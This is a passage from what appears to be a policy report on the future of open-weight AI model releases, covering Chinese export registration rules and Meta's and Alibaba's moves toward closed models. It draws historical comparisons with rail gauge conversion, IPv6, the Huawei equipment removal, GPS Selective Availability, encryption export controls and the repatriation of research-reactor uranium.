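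That rule took effect on 16 October, regardless of the consultation. Exporters of any listed technology must register first. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the requirement covers anyone who licenses the technology for use abroad and applies to exports already under way. An open licence lets anyone use the weights, including people abroad, so publishing weights would seem to count as licensing for use abroad.

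The Shanghai developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had completed the technology export registration with China's Ministry of Commerce that it needed to open-source several models and license them abroad, including some it had not yet released (第一财经, *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*, 2026). DeepSeek had registered too. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that AI companies could carry on with commercialisation "as usual".

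Registration may even have helped these companies. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), from the Chinese financial newswire 财联社, cites a founder who said that smaller developers used to have to guess where the limits were and had held back overseas to be safe. A broker's analyst said that foreign customers had been hesitating for the same reason. Both had an interest in sounding optimistic, but companies can plan more easily when they know the rules.

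Policy could change more suddenly under the banned category, which includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code. If officials applied that entry to any general model that can write effective malware, the strongest open models could not legally leave China, even with an automatic licence, which covers only restricted technology. Officials do not seem to read the entry that broadly yet. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, despite its hacking capabilities, nearly three weeks after the registration rule began.

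In August, Webster thought hacking risk might eventually push Beijing toward control, but unrest at home probably would not. Officials are confident they can control the Chinese internet, where users must prove their identity and platforms monitor what they post. Beijing later allowed the release of K3.1 Pro, which tested its tolerance more than any model Webster could have considered.

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in an October commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, saw the draft as a sign of a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open models. Public comment closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have been published by early December. Earlier revisions took about six months and about a year to go from draft to final text, so this one could easily last well into 2027, and companies must keep registering until the text is final.

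### Meta after Llama

Meta could change its release policy without anyone's permission. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a defence of open models alongside Llama 3.1. He wrote that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away.

Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Meta then spent billions of dollars on a new laboratory and hiring researchers from competitors. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. In 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model and promised a smaller open one.

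Safety concerns, money and embarrassment about Llama 4 could each explain Meta's change, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each mattered. Meta has just paid for a very expensive laboratory, so it has an obvious reason to want something to sell. If it kept its flagship model closed and released smaller open models, it would be following much the same practice as Google and OpenAI.

The change probably did Meta little harm, because most developers starting new projects were already choosing other models over Llama. If Meta had closed its best model in August 2024, when Llama was most popular as a base, many more people would have had to change their plans.

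The national projects built on Llama can keep their copies, but they now have to either rely on Meta's smaller model being good enough or switch to another model family.

Meta still signed the July letter. This didn't contradict its own decisions, because the signatories asked the government not to restrict open models but did not promise to publish any. The letter shows how much pressure the industry can put on Washington, but none of the 270 organisations that signed it can put similar pressure on Meta.

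### Alibaba's mixed terms

Alibaba has pulled back less and still publishes many models, though its largest open model has stricter terms. *Open weights are quietly closing up*, daily.dev's summary of a May 2026 blog post, reports that Alibaba increasingly offers models only through its own service, and that Moonshot and Mistral have added restrictions to their licences.

Alibaba had already kept some of its biggest models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, so this is a change in proportion more than a break with past practice. It is also easy to miss, because a licence change first affects hosting companies, which have to negotiate or pay, while a university that runs the model for research may notice nothing. A developer can tighten its terms several times without announcing that it has given up on openness.

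Even customers who have never used an open model may pay higher prices if open releases stop. The blogger compares open weights to generic drugs, which hold down the price of branded ones. The argument comes from the economics of contestable markets, in which even a dominant seller must keep its prices low if a competitor could easily take its customers.

Suppose a company can use an open model for a job at $2, or a closed model that does it better. If the improvement is worth $3 to the company, the closed provider can charge up to $5. If developers then stop publishing weights and the open model ages until the closed one is worth $7 more, the provider can charge up to $9 for the same job. The old weights are still free to download, but they no longer limit the price much.

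Competition among closed providers could keep the price below $9, but the blogger fears that a few Western and Chinese laboratories would compete too little. That is possible, though developers were still releasing strong new open models in November.

### Whether the American result shows entrenchment

Pierson's theory predicts that people who benefit from a policy will organise when somebody threatens it. They did so quickly and in large numbers in July 2026, but it is harder to show that they changed the outcome.

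The ban had no published text, doubtful legal authority and no support from the companies it would have protected. It would also have contradicted the administration's AI Action Plan, which had endorsed open models a year earlier. A proposal that weak might have failed even if no one had signed anything opposing it. The July episode is therefore weak evidence of what the industry could do against a well-drafted restriction that an administration really wanted.

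The August exemption is somewhat better evidence of influence, but officials who believed in the Action Plan might have written it unprompted. In that case, it would show only that the policy had not changed.

Internal government records would be the most helpful evidence of whether the letter mattered. It probably did if officials had drafted an order by 22 July and dropped it after the letter, but probably not if the lawyers had already told them that the order would fail in court. The companies' lobbying records for August could show whether anyone asked for the exemption.

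Without such records, the next attempt will have to serve as the test of whether American policy is entrenched. A good test would be a bill with clear legal authority that Congress considered soon after a serious attack that investigators had traced to an open model. If the bill failed anyway, and members who had favoured it changed their votes under pressure from companies and users, it would be fair to call the policy entrenched. A bill aimed only at Chinese models would test only whether companies such as DoorDash will defend the models they use or just the principle of open release.

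### Whether Beijing can turn more cheaply

The Chinese government adopted a binding registration rule about four months after its first reported talks. The ministries didn't need a vote, and nobody sued. A government with this much control over its companies can create the power to restrict open weights faster than the US government can.

So far Beijing has hardly used that power. The harshest ideas of July would have ended foreign downloads of the best models, while the October draft lets open releases go ahead. The ministry says it consulted research institutes, trade groups and the main companies beforehand and took account of the industry's needs. Chinese developers may therefore have achieved in private much of what American companies sought with a public letter. Officials may also have mentioned the harshest ideas to see how companies would react, without ever taking them very seriously.

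Political control prevents only some of the losses from a reversal. Beijing can keep Alibaba from complaining in public, but it cannot make a Thai laboratory keep building on Qwen once Alibaba stops releasing new versions. Startups with too few chips to serve users worldwide would also lose the people who now run the models on their own hardware. These losses would be about as large in a country with no lobbyists, though a government under less pressure from lobbying may be readier to accept them.

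The first refusal of an automatic licence would be informative, but people outside China might never learn of it. Delays would be easier to detect. Researchers could list every major Chinese model since early 2025 and count the days between its launch as an online service and the publication of its weights. If, after October 2026, that gap grew from days to months, or more of the best models never appeared on Hugging Face, the registration rule would be the first explanation to consider, although a developer short of money might withhold its weights regardless of the rule.

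## What it cost to change earlier technical standards

So far, neither the US nor the Chinese government has forced many users to give up a model they had built on, so older technologies offer better evidence of what that might cost. Railways in the American South changed the width of their tracks in two days in 1886. Internet companies have spent about three decades changing their address system and are roughly halfway through. American phone companies are still removing Chinese equipment that regulators first acted against in 2019. Munich spent ten years moving its computers to Linux before deciding to move them back.

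### Thirteen thousand miles of track

The first American railways were local, and each chief engineer picked a gauge (the distance between the rails) without expecting the lines to connect. By the early 1880s, most of the country had settled on 4 feet 8.5 inches, but nearly 70% of Southern track was 5 feet wide.

Where the two railway gauges met, workers lifted each car with a steam hoist and swapped the wheel assemblies underneath. Railways needed yards full of spare wheels in both sizes, trains had to wait their turn, and cars on mismatched wheels damaged the track and could tip over on curves (Gross, 2019, *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*).

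A railway in the middle of the South would have lost by converting alone, because it would have cut itself off from its neighbours, and one at the edge would have gained little, because the break between gauges would just have moved to the other end of its line. But most of the large Southern railways belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed freight prices and had its own full-time staff. Its members decided in July 1885 to convert the following year and agreed on the dates in February 1886. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run on both.

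The railways did much of the work beforehand. They took some cars and engines out of service to adjust the wheels. According to the blog post *The Days They Changed the Gauge*, workers also hammered in the inside spikes at the new width, so that they had to move only one rail on the day of the change. Traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May 1886. Crews converted 13,000 miles of track in 36 hours, and trains were running again on 1 June.

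Gross puts the total cost at $1.2 million or more (about $31 million in 2019 money), which was less than $100 a mile at the time. The railways paid it themselves. One spent about 1.6 times what the breaks in gauge had been costing it directly each year, so it could expect to recover the money in under two years. On the shorter routes Gross studied, the railways' share of freight from the North rose from 40% to 56%, while steamships' share fell. Customers no longer faced delays where the gauge changed, but the cartel did not lower its prices.

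Gross thinks the gauge change might not have happened then, or on that scale, without a cartel or mergers. The cartel made it much easier for the remaining railways to convert at the same time, but it was not strictly necessary. Railways in other regions had already abandoned three other gauges, and two major lines into the South had converted on their own in 1881 and 1885.

A handful of laboratories publish most of the leading open models, so they could in principle agree on a change as the railways did. But once its neighbours had converted, a railway had good reason to convert too and no reason to go back, whereas a laboratory that kept publishing weights after most others stopped would gain their users. The laboratories would therefore need someone to enforce their agreement. The cartel's prices are also a reason for caution about the antitrust exemption that American laboratories want,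 because companies that cooperate for a good technical reason may keep the savings instead of passing them on to customers.

### Two internets side by side

Every device on the internet needs a numerical address. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in use since 1983, allows about 4.3 billion of them. In the 1990s engineers designed a successor, IPv6, which allows far more. IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, but IPv4 messages only have space for 32-bit addresses, so a device that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4.

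A network that adopted IPv6 early still had to run IPv4 to reach networks that hadn't. A presentation from APNIC (2026), which allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, concludes that everyone has to run both systems before anyone can drop the old one. heise online's *Commentary on IPv6 slowdowns* complains that running both means assigning addresses twice and monitoring two systems for faults.

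APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) explains that operators gain nothing tangible in costs, revenue or market share from spending on IPv6 alongside IPv4. Newer companies have better reasons to adopt IPv6. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives the example of Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator that had no large investment in IPv4 to protect and could save money by building mainly on IPv6.

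*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of people reaching Google's services over IPv6 passed 50% for the first time on 28 March 2026. APNIC, which weights its measurements by each country's number of internet users, got 42% in April. The share is 73% in France and 10% in Spain. Huston (2025), APNIC's chief scientist, recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* that in the early 1990s nobody could imagine the move to IPv6 taking more than five years. Huston now projects that it will last until 2045.

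Thousands of operators pay for the change out of their own budgets, so its total cost is hard to establish. In 2005 the research organisation RTI International forecast that it would cost about $25 billion over 25 years in the United States alone.

A hospital can replace Qwen with Gemma much more easily than an early adopter could switch to IPv6. The hospital can still exchange letters with hospitals that use Qwen, so it gets the full benefit of the new model immediately and can switch off the old one.

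The slow spread of IPv6 is more relevant to governments that rely on encouragement. When the old system keeps working and nobody sets a deadline, people who are content with it can keep using it for decades. A government that withdrew its support for open models without restricting them might see little change for a long time. However, models become outdated, whereas an IPv4 address from 1990 still works as well as it did then.

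### Taking down Huawei and ZTE

In November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, barred phone companies from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers it considered a threat to national security. Many small rural carriers had bought Huawei or ZTE equipment because it was cheap. In March 2020 a law created a programme to reimburse carriers for replacing it.

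In estimates published in September 2020, carriers that used the equipment put the total cost of removing it at $1.837 billion, according to the FCC's *Third Report and Order* (2021). Congress provided $1.9 billion that December, which looked like enough.

When the carriers applied for the money, the FCC approved $4.98 billion in costs, 2.7 times the first estimate. Congress had since allowed larger carriers to apply, but small ones still accounted for most of the total. In 2022 the FCC could give carriers only 39.5% of their approved amounts. Congress did not cover the shortfall until December 2024, when it let the agency borrow another $3.08 billion. A carrier that could not pay for a new antenna had good reason to leave the old one up, so some of the equipment Congress considered dangerous stayed in service for years longer.

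Small carriers got access to their full funding in spring 2025 and had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By June they had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) puts the count at 13 in December 2025. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by then, so the final cost is still unknown.

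Most of the carriers that missed the deadline received extensions. The FCC's September notice, *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement* (2026), gives 8 November as the current deadline for most small carriers and extends one company's to March 2027. Country Wireless, in northern Wisconsin, had five sites left on structures whose owner admits only certified crews, and the crew it had booked withdrew. NfinityLink faced a wait of up to a year for network equipment because data centre builders were taking so much of the supply.

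A ban on Chinese open models would put American hospitals in much the same position as the carriers, since the government would make the decision and they would have to carry it out. Hospitals could move faster because replacing a model requires no work on cell towers. But their first cost estimates might be no better. The carriers underestimated the cost of replacing equipment they owned and operated, while a hospital may not know which of its software products contain an open model. If hospitals' costs overran by the same proportion, the $105 million that 500 of them might spend on an immediate move would become about $285 million. A government that budgeted only $105 million could leave many of them running the banned models while it looked for the rest of the money.

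### Munich moves to Linux and back

In 2003 Munich's city council voted to replace Microsoft Windows with Linux on about 14,000 computers. Microsoft was ending support for the version the city used, so Munich faced a large upgrade anyway, and councillors wanted to depend less on a single supplier. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, personally offered the mayor better terms, without success.

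Munich finished its LiMux project in 2013, with roughly 15,000 computers on Linux. The city claimed to have saved more than €10 million compared with staying on Windows. A Hewlett-Packard study commissioned by Microsoft found that Linux had cost far more than Windows would have. The city disputed the study's assumptions.

LiMux lost its political backing soon afterwards. Dieter Reiter, who became mayor in 2014, was openly sceptical of it, as was the deputy mayor from his coalition partner. Staff had good reason to complain, because documents sometimes lost their formatting when they passed between the city's office software and Microsoft's, and some specialised programs ran only on Windows. But consultants from Accenture, a Microsoft partner, traced many of the city's computer problems to how it had divided responsibility among departments. The head of the city's own IT service said in 2017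 that he saw no pressing technical reason to go back to Windows.

The council voted that November to move about 29,000 computers to Windows 10, at a cost of roughly €50 million. The move was due to finish in 2020. The cost was much more than the city claimed to have saved with Linux, but the move to Windows covered about twice as many machines, and the city would have had to spend some of the money under any system. Local taxpayers paid for both moves. In 2020 a new coalition of Greens and Social Democrats agreed to prefer open-source software again wherever it was practical and affordable.

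Munich abandoned LiMux after a change of mayor, despite ten years of work and thousands of trained users. Ukraine's choice of Gemma is much more recent and has fewer people invested in it, so it is probably no harder to reverse. Munich also shows that a government can reverse a policy without good evidence that it failed, if the government controls the budget and nobody outside has to switch too.

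### Adapters

Leaving a standard costs less if the old and new systems can work together. Economists call a device that connects otherwise incompatible systems a gateway technology. Paul David, whose history of the QWERTY keyboard started the dispute over lock-in, developed the idea with Julie Bunn in a 1988 paper on electricity.

In the 1880s, some American power stations supplied direct current and others alternating current. Alternating current was much cheaper to send over long distances, but streetcars and many factory motors needed direct current. The rotary converter, invented in the late 1880s, turned either kind into the other. A power company could build one large alternating-current station and use converters to supply its old direct-current network, without replacing every customer's motor. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, the 1991 French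 edition of a paper by David and Bunn, examines how the converter helped alternating current expand and displace direct current between 1890 and 1910.

An adapter lets people replace a system piece by piece, but it can also remove their reason to finish. Suppose incompatibility costs a company 10 a year and converting would cost 30 once. The conversion would pay for itself in three years. If an adapter cuts the annual cost to 2, that would take 15 years, and the company may never convert.

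The Southern railways' hoists were slow and expensive enough that the railways still wanted to convert. Internet operators have a better adapter in network address translation, which lets many devices share one IPv4 address, so they feel less pressure to adopt IPv6. Translation can also help operators move to IPv6. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* that Google now lets some customers run large computing clusters on IPv6 alone, with a translator for reaching services that have only IPv4 addresses. Large AI deployments are one reason for the change, because they can run out of private IPv4 addresses before chips or electricity.

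AI models have several adapters of their own, including OpenAI's request format. The GGUF file format, popular with people who run models at home, lets the same program load weights from many model families. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, connects models to outside tools such as databases and calendars, so a developer can write a connection once and use it with any model that supports the protocol.

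These adapters do less than a rotary converter did. A streetcar motor received the same kind of current whether it came from a converter or an old direct-current station. A common interface delivers a hospital's request to the new model, but the output may differ from the old model's, so the hospital still has to repeat its tests and safety approval.

Training the new model on the old one's answers may be the nearest thing to a converter for a model's behaviour. A hospital with its own copy of Qwen could run it on thousands of past cases and use the results to tune Gemma, even if Alibaba had stopped publishing models. The new model would pick up some of the old one's mistakes, so doctors would have to check a sample. Some licences also restrict this use. Still, the method could help a hospital that had lost its original tuning examples.

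Common interfaces also make it easier to switch from open-weight models to hosted ones, since OpenAI designed its format for a hosted service. This makes a restriction on open weights less disruptive for users who may legally send their data elsewhere.

### Who decides and who pays

| Case | Must users move together? | Can old and new coexist? | Does the cost fall on those who decide? | Is physical equipment involved? |
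|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern railways | Mostly | Yes, with hoists and delays | Yes, and they kept the gains | Yes, but they mostly adjusted what they had |
| IPv6 | No, but IPv4 must stay until nearly everyone has moved | Yes, with double the work | Yes, but much of the benefit goes to others | Some |
| Huawei and ZTE | No | Technically yes | Only after Congress provided full funding | Yes, and much of it was scarce |
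| Munich | Within the city, largely | Yes | Yes, through the city budget | Little |
| Open-weight models | Rarely | Yes | Usually not | Little, unless the new model needs different hardware |

The gauge change was neither slow nor expensive, even though the railways had to switch together, because the cartel could organise them all and the railways that paid for the work also profited from it. Each operator can move to IPv6 when it likes but has no strong reason to hurry. Replacement of Huawei equipment sped up after Congress covered the full cost, although the approaching deadline probably helped. These few cases suggest that it matters more whether those who pay for a change also benefit from it than whether users have to move on the same day.

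Physical equipment makes a standard harder to change mostly when people have to buy new parts or hire scarce specialists. The railways altered an enormous amount of equipment, but they reused their rails and mainly needed labour. The phone companies had to wait for antennas, generators and certified crews.

By most of these measures, open-weight models are easy to stop using. One hospital can switch while another stays, and either can run two models during the change. The main exceptions are teams that build on each other's adapted models, as Sahabat-AI does with SEA-LION. A government could also let existing users delay switching until their next upgrade, whereas the Southern railways could not easily have converted only half their track.

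Open-weight models compare least favorably with earlier standards in who pays for the change. A developer that keeps its next model closed may earn more while its old users pay to switch. If a government bans a family of models, others also pay most of the cost unless it compensates them. The decision therefore costs the developer or government little, but it is slow to carry out because users will ask for exemptions or put off the work. Hospitals with tight budgets would probably need the kind of help that Congress gave the carriers.

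### Copies and antennas

Models differ from railways and antennas because anyone can copy them without limit, which helps users who have to switch. NfinityLink had to compete with data centres for equipment, but 500 hospitals could download the same replacement model on the same afternoon. Shortages like those that delayed the phone companies would affect only hospitals that also needed new hardware.

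Copying also makes it impossible to retire the old model for everyone. When a Southern crew moved a rail, the old track was gone. Phone companies must dispose of their Huawei equipment as well as replace it, and the FCC sends inspectors to check. In May 2026 the agency proposed a $14,000 penalty against a company for allegedly refusing to let inspectors in. Inspectors can do this because a carrier's equipment is at a known address and can't be duplicated overnight, whereas Qwen's weights can be copied quickly and kept in unknown places.

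## What happened when governments tried to take back technology they had shared

FCC inspectors know where to find Huawei antennas, but the US government has had mixed results controlling technologies that it shared more freely or that spread without its approval. It opened satellite navigation to the world and then gradually gave up its ability to degrade the signal. In the 1990s it tried to stop strong encryption from leaving the country, and it largely gave up in 2000. It also exported research reactors that ran on uranium suitable for bombs, and has spent almost half a century getting the uranium back.

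### The deliberate error in GPS

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver can work out its location from the signals of at least four satellites. For most of the 1990s, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, using a feature called Selective Availability. It shifted the satellites' clock signals and altered their broadcast orbital data in a coded pattern that military receivers could remove. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, an official briefing from 2000, puts the resulting error for civilians at about 100 metres.

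The 1973 memo that set up the GPS programme included an instruction to consider civilian needs, and the Pentagon announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. Popular histories, however, date civilian GPS from 1983. On 1 September of that year, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. Two weeks later the White House (1983) offered civilian aircraft the use of GPS once it was working. Weeden (2025), in a history for the Aerospace Corporation, found no directive that changed anything as a result.

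The offer had no legal force, but it became awkward to go back on because officials in later disputes kept citing it as the founding goal for civilian use. Xi's endorsement of open source could gain the same kind of authority if enough Chinese officials find it useful to quote.

At first, the government could change civilian access with a single order, and it did so repeatedly. The military switched the error on in March 1990. That September it set the error to zero for the Gulf War, when American troops were short of military receivers and relied on thousands of civilian ones. It restored the error in July 1991.

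Civilians found ways around the error that the Pentagon was paying to add to the GPS signal. In differential GPS, a station at a known location measures how wrong the signal is and broadcasts a correction, which reduces the position error to between 1 and 7 metres. The Department of Transportation began paying for its own correction service for aircraft, which the Pentagon regarded as a threat to national security.

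President Clinton tried to settle the quarrel with a directive in March 1996. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) said the government would keep providing the civilian signal worldwide without direct fees, and intended to end the deliberate error within a decade. From 2000 the president would decide every year whether to keep the error. Congress wrote free service into the 1998 defence authorisation act. To reassure airlines, the Pentagon promised at least six years' notice before discontinuing GPS, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1996). No developer of open-weight models seems to have promised its users anything comparable about its next release.

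### From an order to new satellites

The error ended sooner than the directive required. Memos from April 2000, published by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), show why officials were willing to end it. The defence secretary had concluded that the error had "minimal military utility", and the military had learned to block GPS within a single region. Clinton's advisers also hoped that a better free signal would discourage Europe from building Galileo, a rival system.

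In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) told the public that civilian users would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. The order to the Pentagon set the deliberate error to zero on every satellite but barred the Pentagon from doing anything that would prevent the error from being reactivated. Clinton's advisers had explained that removing the degradation feature would be costly, and that it might be useful against an unexpected threat.

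Users therefore had a better signal but no guarantee that it would last. The government did not restore the deliberate error after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but users still worried that it might. In September 2007 President Bush agreed to stop buying satellites that could degrade the civilian signal. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (2007) says that this would not materially improve performance. The decision was meant to remove what the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) calls "a source of uncertainty".

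| Date | What the US government did | What it would have taken to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Offered GPS to civilian aircraft | Another statement |
| 1996 | Promised free service and an end to the error, by directive | A new directive |
| 1998 act | Put free service into law | A vote in Congress |
| May 2000 | Set the error to zero | An order to the satellites' operators |
| September 2007 | Decided to buy satellites without the feature | A different design, until the first launch |
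| From 2018 | Launched those satellites | New satellites |

After the 2007 decision, reversing the policy began to require new hardware as well as a new order. *Selective Availability*, an official summary, describes the decision as making the policy of 2000 permanent, but the decision takes effect only as new satellites are launched. Mediate (2026), in *GPS Operations / Modernization Update*, listed 32 satellites in service that April, of which nine were the new GPS III model and 23 were older.

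A receiver needs four satellites to fix its position. If it has ten GPS satellites in view, on average about three of them will be GPS III. An order to restore the error might therefore still spoil many fixes, assuming the older satellites can still carry it out. The average would reach four if 13 of the 32 satellites were GPS III or later. That will probably happen within a few years, since the Space Force plans to buy up to 22 of a later model.

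By then, restoring the error may hardly matter. Washington's attempts to talk Europe out of Galileo only strengthened European support for it, according to Weeden. Many phones now use European, Russian and Chinese satellites alongside American ones, so restoring the error would mainly hurt people with older equipment. More people would also object now. The government estimated in its talking points that there were more than four million GPS receivers in 2000, while Mediate counts over six billion users in 2026.

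The United States kept some control over GPS. The White House's *Space Policy Directive 7* (2021) promises free worldwide access, but also better ways to deny hostile users the signal within an area of military operations. Officials gave up their power to degrade everyone's signal only after they had developed a way to deny it in a limited area. A government that allows the release of a powerful model's weights has no such substitute, because nobody can disable downloaded copies in one region while leaving them working elsewhere.

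### Four pages of source code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could fairly easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, but stronger ones usually needed an individual licence. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a version with strong encryption in the US and a weaker one abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

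Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had already shown how hard it would be to keep strong encryption inside the United States. In 1991 he wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it to friends, who put it on the internet. Copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators considered for about three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, though punishing him would not have recovered any of the copies. They closed the case in 1996 without charges.

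The rules also had a loophole that let people export source code, the text that programmers write, without a licence if they printed it on paper, though the same text on a floppy disk needed one. In 1997 PGP's supporters shipped books of its source code from the United States to Europe, where volunteers scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued to challenge the rules in 1995. He had asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The department said he needed one for both the program and an academic paper about the method. It withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued.

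The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes how the licensing worked by then. Posting a program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. Officials could refuse a licence if they thought the export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

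Two of the three judges ruled that these rules violated the right to free speech. The government had argued that code was different from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer directly. The majority replied that programmers write source code for people as well as machines to read, and that a text is still protected if it is also useful. They offered no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so the ruling does not settle how a court would treat model weights, which people cannot read.

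The ruling did not end the controls, though people often cite it as if it had. A commentary the following week, FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), called it "a huge 'if'" whether the decision would remain the law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the judges sent the case back. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but he lost in 2003 because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case.

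Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export most consumer encryption of any strength after one technical review. People could post source code freely if they notified the government. The lawsuits probably helped, but so did lobbying by software companies, which were losing foreign customers to competitors that could sell strong encryption.

The encryption controls partly worked from the government's point of view. PGP was awkward to use, and most people never tried it. Much of the world used whatever encryption came with its browser, so American intelligence agencies probably had several more years of readable traffic. Restrictions on open weights could similarly do a good deal to keep a model out of ordinary products, though they would do little to stop people willing to search for the file.

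### The weak keys return

American websites in the 1990s had to serve foreign visitors whose browsers supported only weak encryption. When a browser connects to a secure site, the server picks an encryption method from a list the browser sends. Server software therefore included weak "export-grade" methods for foreign browsers. Almost nobody needed these methods after 2000, but many administrators never switched them off.

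In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited the old option to target modern users. An attacker on the same network intercepts the browser's first message and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption. A server that still supports this replies with a 512-bit RSA key, which was short enough to be legal for export. The browser should reject the key because it never asked for one that short, but a bug in software from Apple, Google and others made it accept.

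The attacker then had to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give the key. By 2015 that took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same temporary key until they restarted, so one calculation could decrypt many connections. The attacker could then read passwords or alter the page.

A team at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA keys. Among the million most popular domains, the share was 9.6%. The affected sites included those of the White House and the National Security Agency. A visitor to an affected site was in danger only if the browser had the bug.

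Logjam, which researchers announced that May, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself rather than a bug in the browser. In a Diffie–Hellman exchange, the browser and server each send a number calculated from a large shared prime, and use the two numbers to compute a secret key. The server signs its number so that the browser can check where it came from. But the signature did not cover the choice of method, so an attacker could request a 512-bit exchange from the server and pass the reply to the browser as part of an ordinary exchange.

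Most of the work in breaking such an exchange depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of preparatory calculations for that prime, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute. About 8.4% of the million most popular domains were vulnerable.

Browser makers and website operators paid to fix a problem that export officials had created two decades earlier. Nobody in 1992 would have included that expense in an estimate of the controls' cost. Although the officials had withdrawn their rule, they could not recall the software that companies had written to comply with it.

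A weakened AI model usually endangers people less directly, because an attacker cannot make a hospital use it. Some applications may be exceptions because they switch to a second model when their first choice is unavailable. If a government required weaker models for export and developers kept them as a fallback for years, an attacker who could interrupt the main service might be able to force customers onto the weaker model.

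### Bringing the uranium home

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States helped dozens of countries build research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. The Soviet Union did the same for its allies.

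Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Fuel is highly enriched if that share is at least 20%, and bombs typically use about 90%. The first exported reactors ran on low-enriched fuel, but scientists wanted more neutrons, and both superpowers soon supplied fuel enriched to 80% or more. The United States exported about 17.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for several hundred bombs under the International Atomic Energy Agency's assumption that a first bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

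In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. Four years later the US Department of Energy began a programme to convert research reactors from highly enriched to low-enriched fuel. In 1990 Iraq began a crash effort to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had sold it, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

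Converting a reactor is hard because the new fuel must fit more uranium into the same space. Fuel enriched to 19.75% needs about 4.7 times as much uranium as fuel enriched to 93% to provide the same amount of uranium-235. Engineers had to invent denser fuels, and they qualified an important one in 1988. The most powerful reactors need a still denser fuel, which has taken decades to develop.

Many operators had little reason to convert quickly. A converted reactor performs about as well as before or slightly worse, and some reactors already had enough fuel for the rest of their working lives. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office found that only 39 of the 105 reactors in the programme had converted or begun to. Another 35 could have converted using existing fuels, but only four planned to.

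The United States also made returning the fuel unnecessarily hard. It stopped accepting highly enriched spent fuel from abroad at the end of 1988 and resumed only in 1996, so operators who were willing to cooperate had nowhere to send it. Under the resumed programme, rich countries paid a fee and the United States paid for poorer ones. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general estimated that the department would probably recover only about half of the 5.2 tonnes the programme covered, and the department had no programme for the other 12.3 tonnes.

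That year the department started a larger effort, with plans to spend more than $450 million. The total cost of the work since 1978 is hard to establish because it has passed through several programmes and foreign governments have paid for part of it. Individual removals could be expensive. When the United States and Russia took 48 kilograms of fresh fuel from a laboratory near Belgrade in 2002, a private foundation had to promise $5 million toward dealing with the spent fuel that remained. The last of the spent fuel left in 2010.

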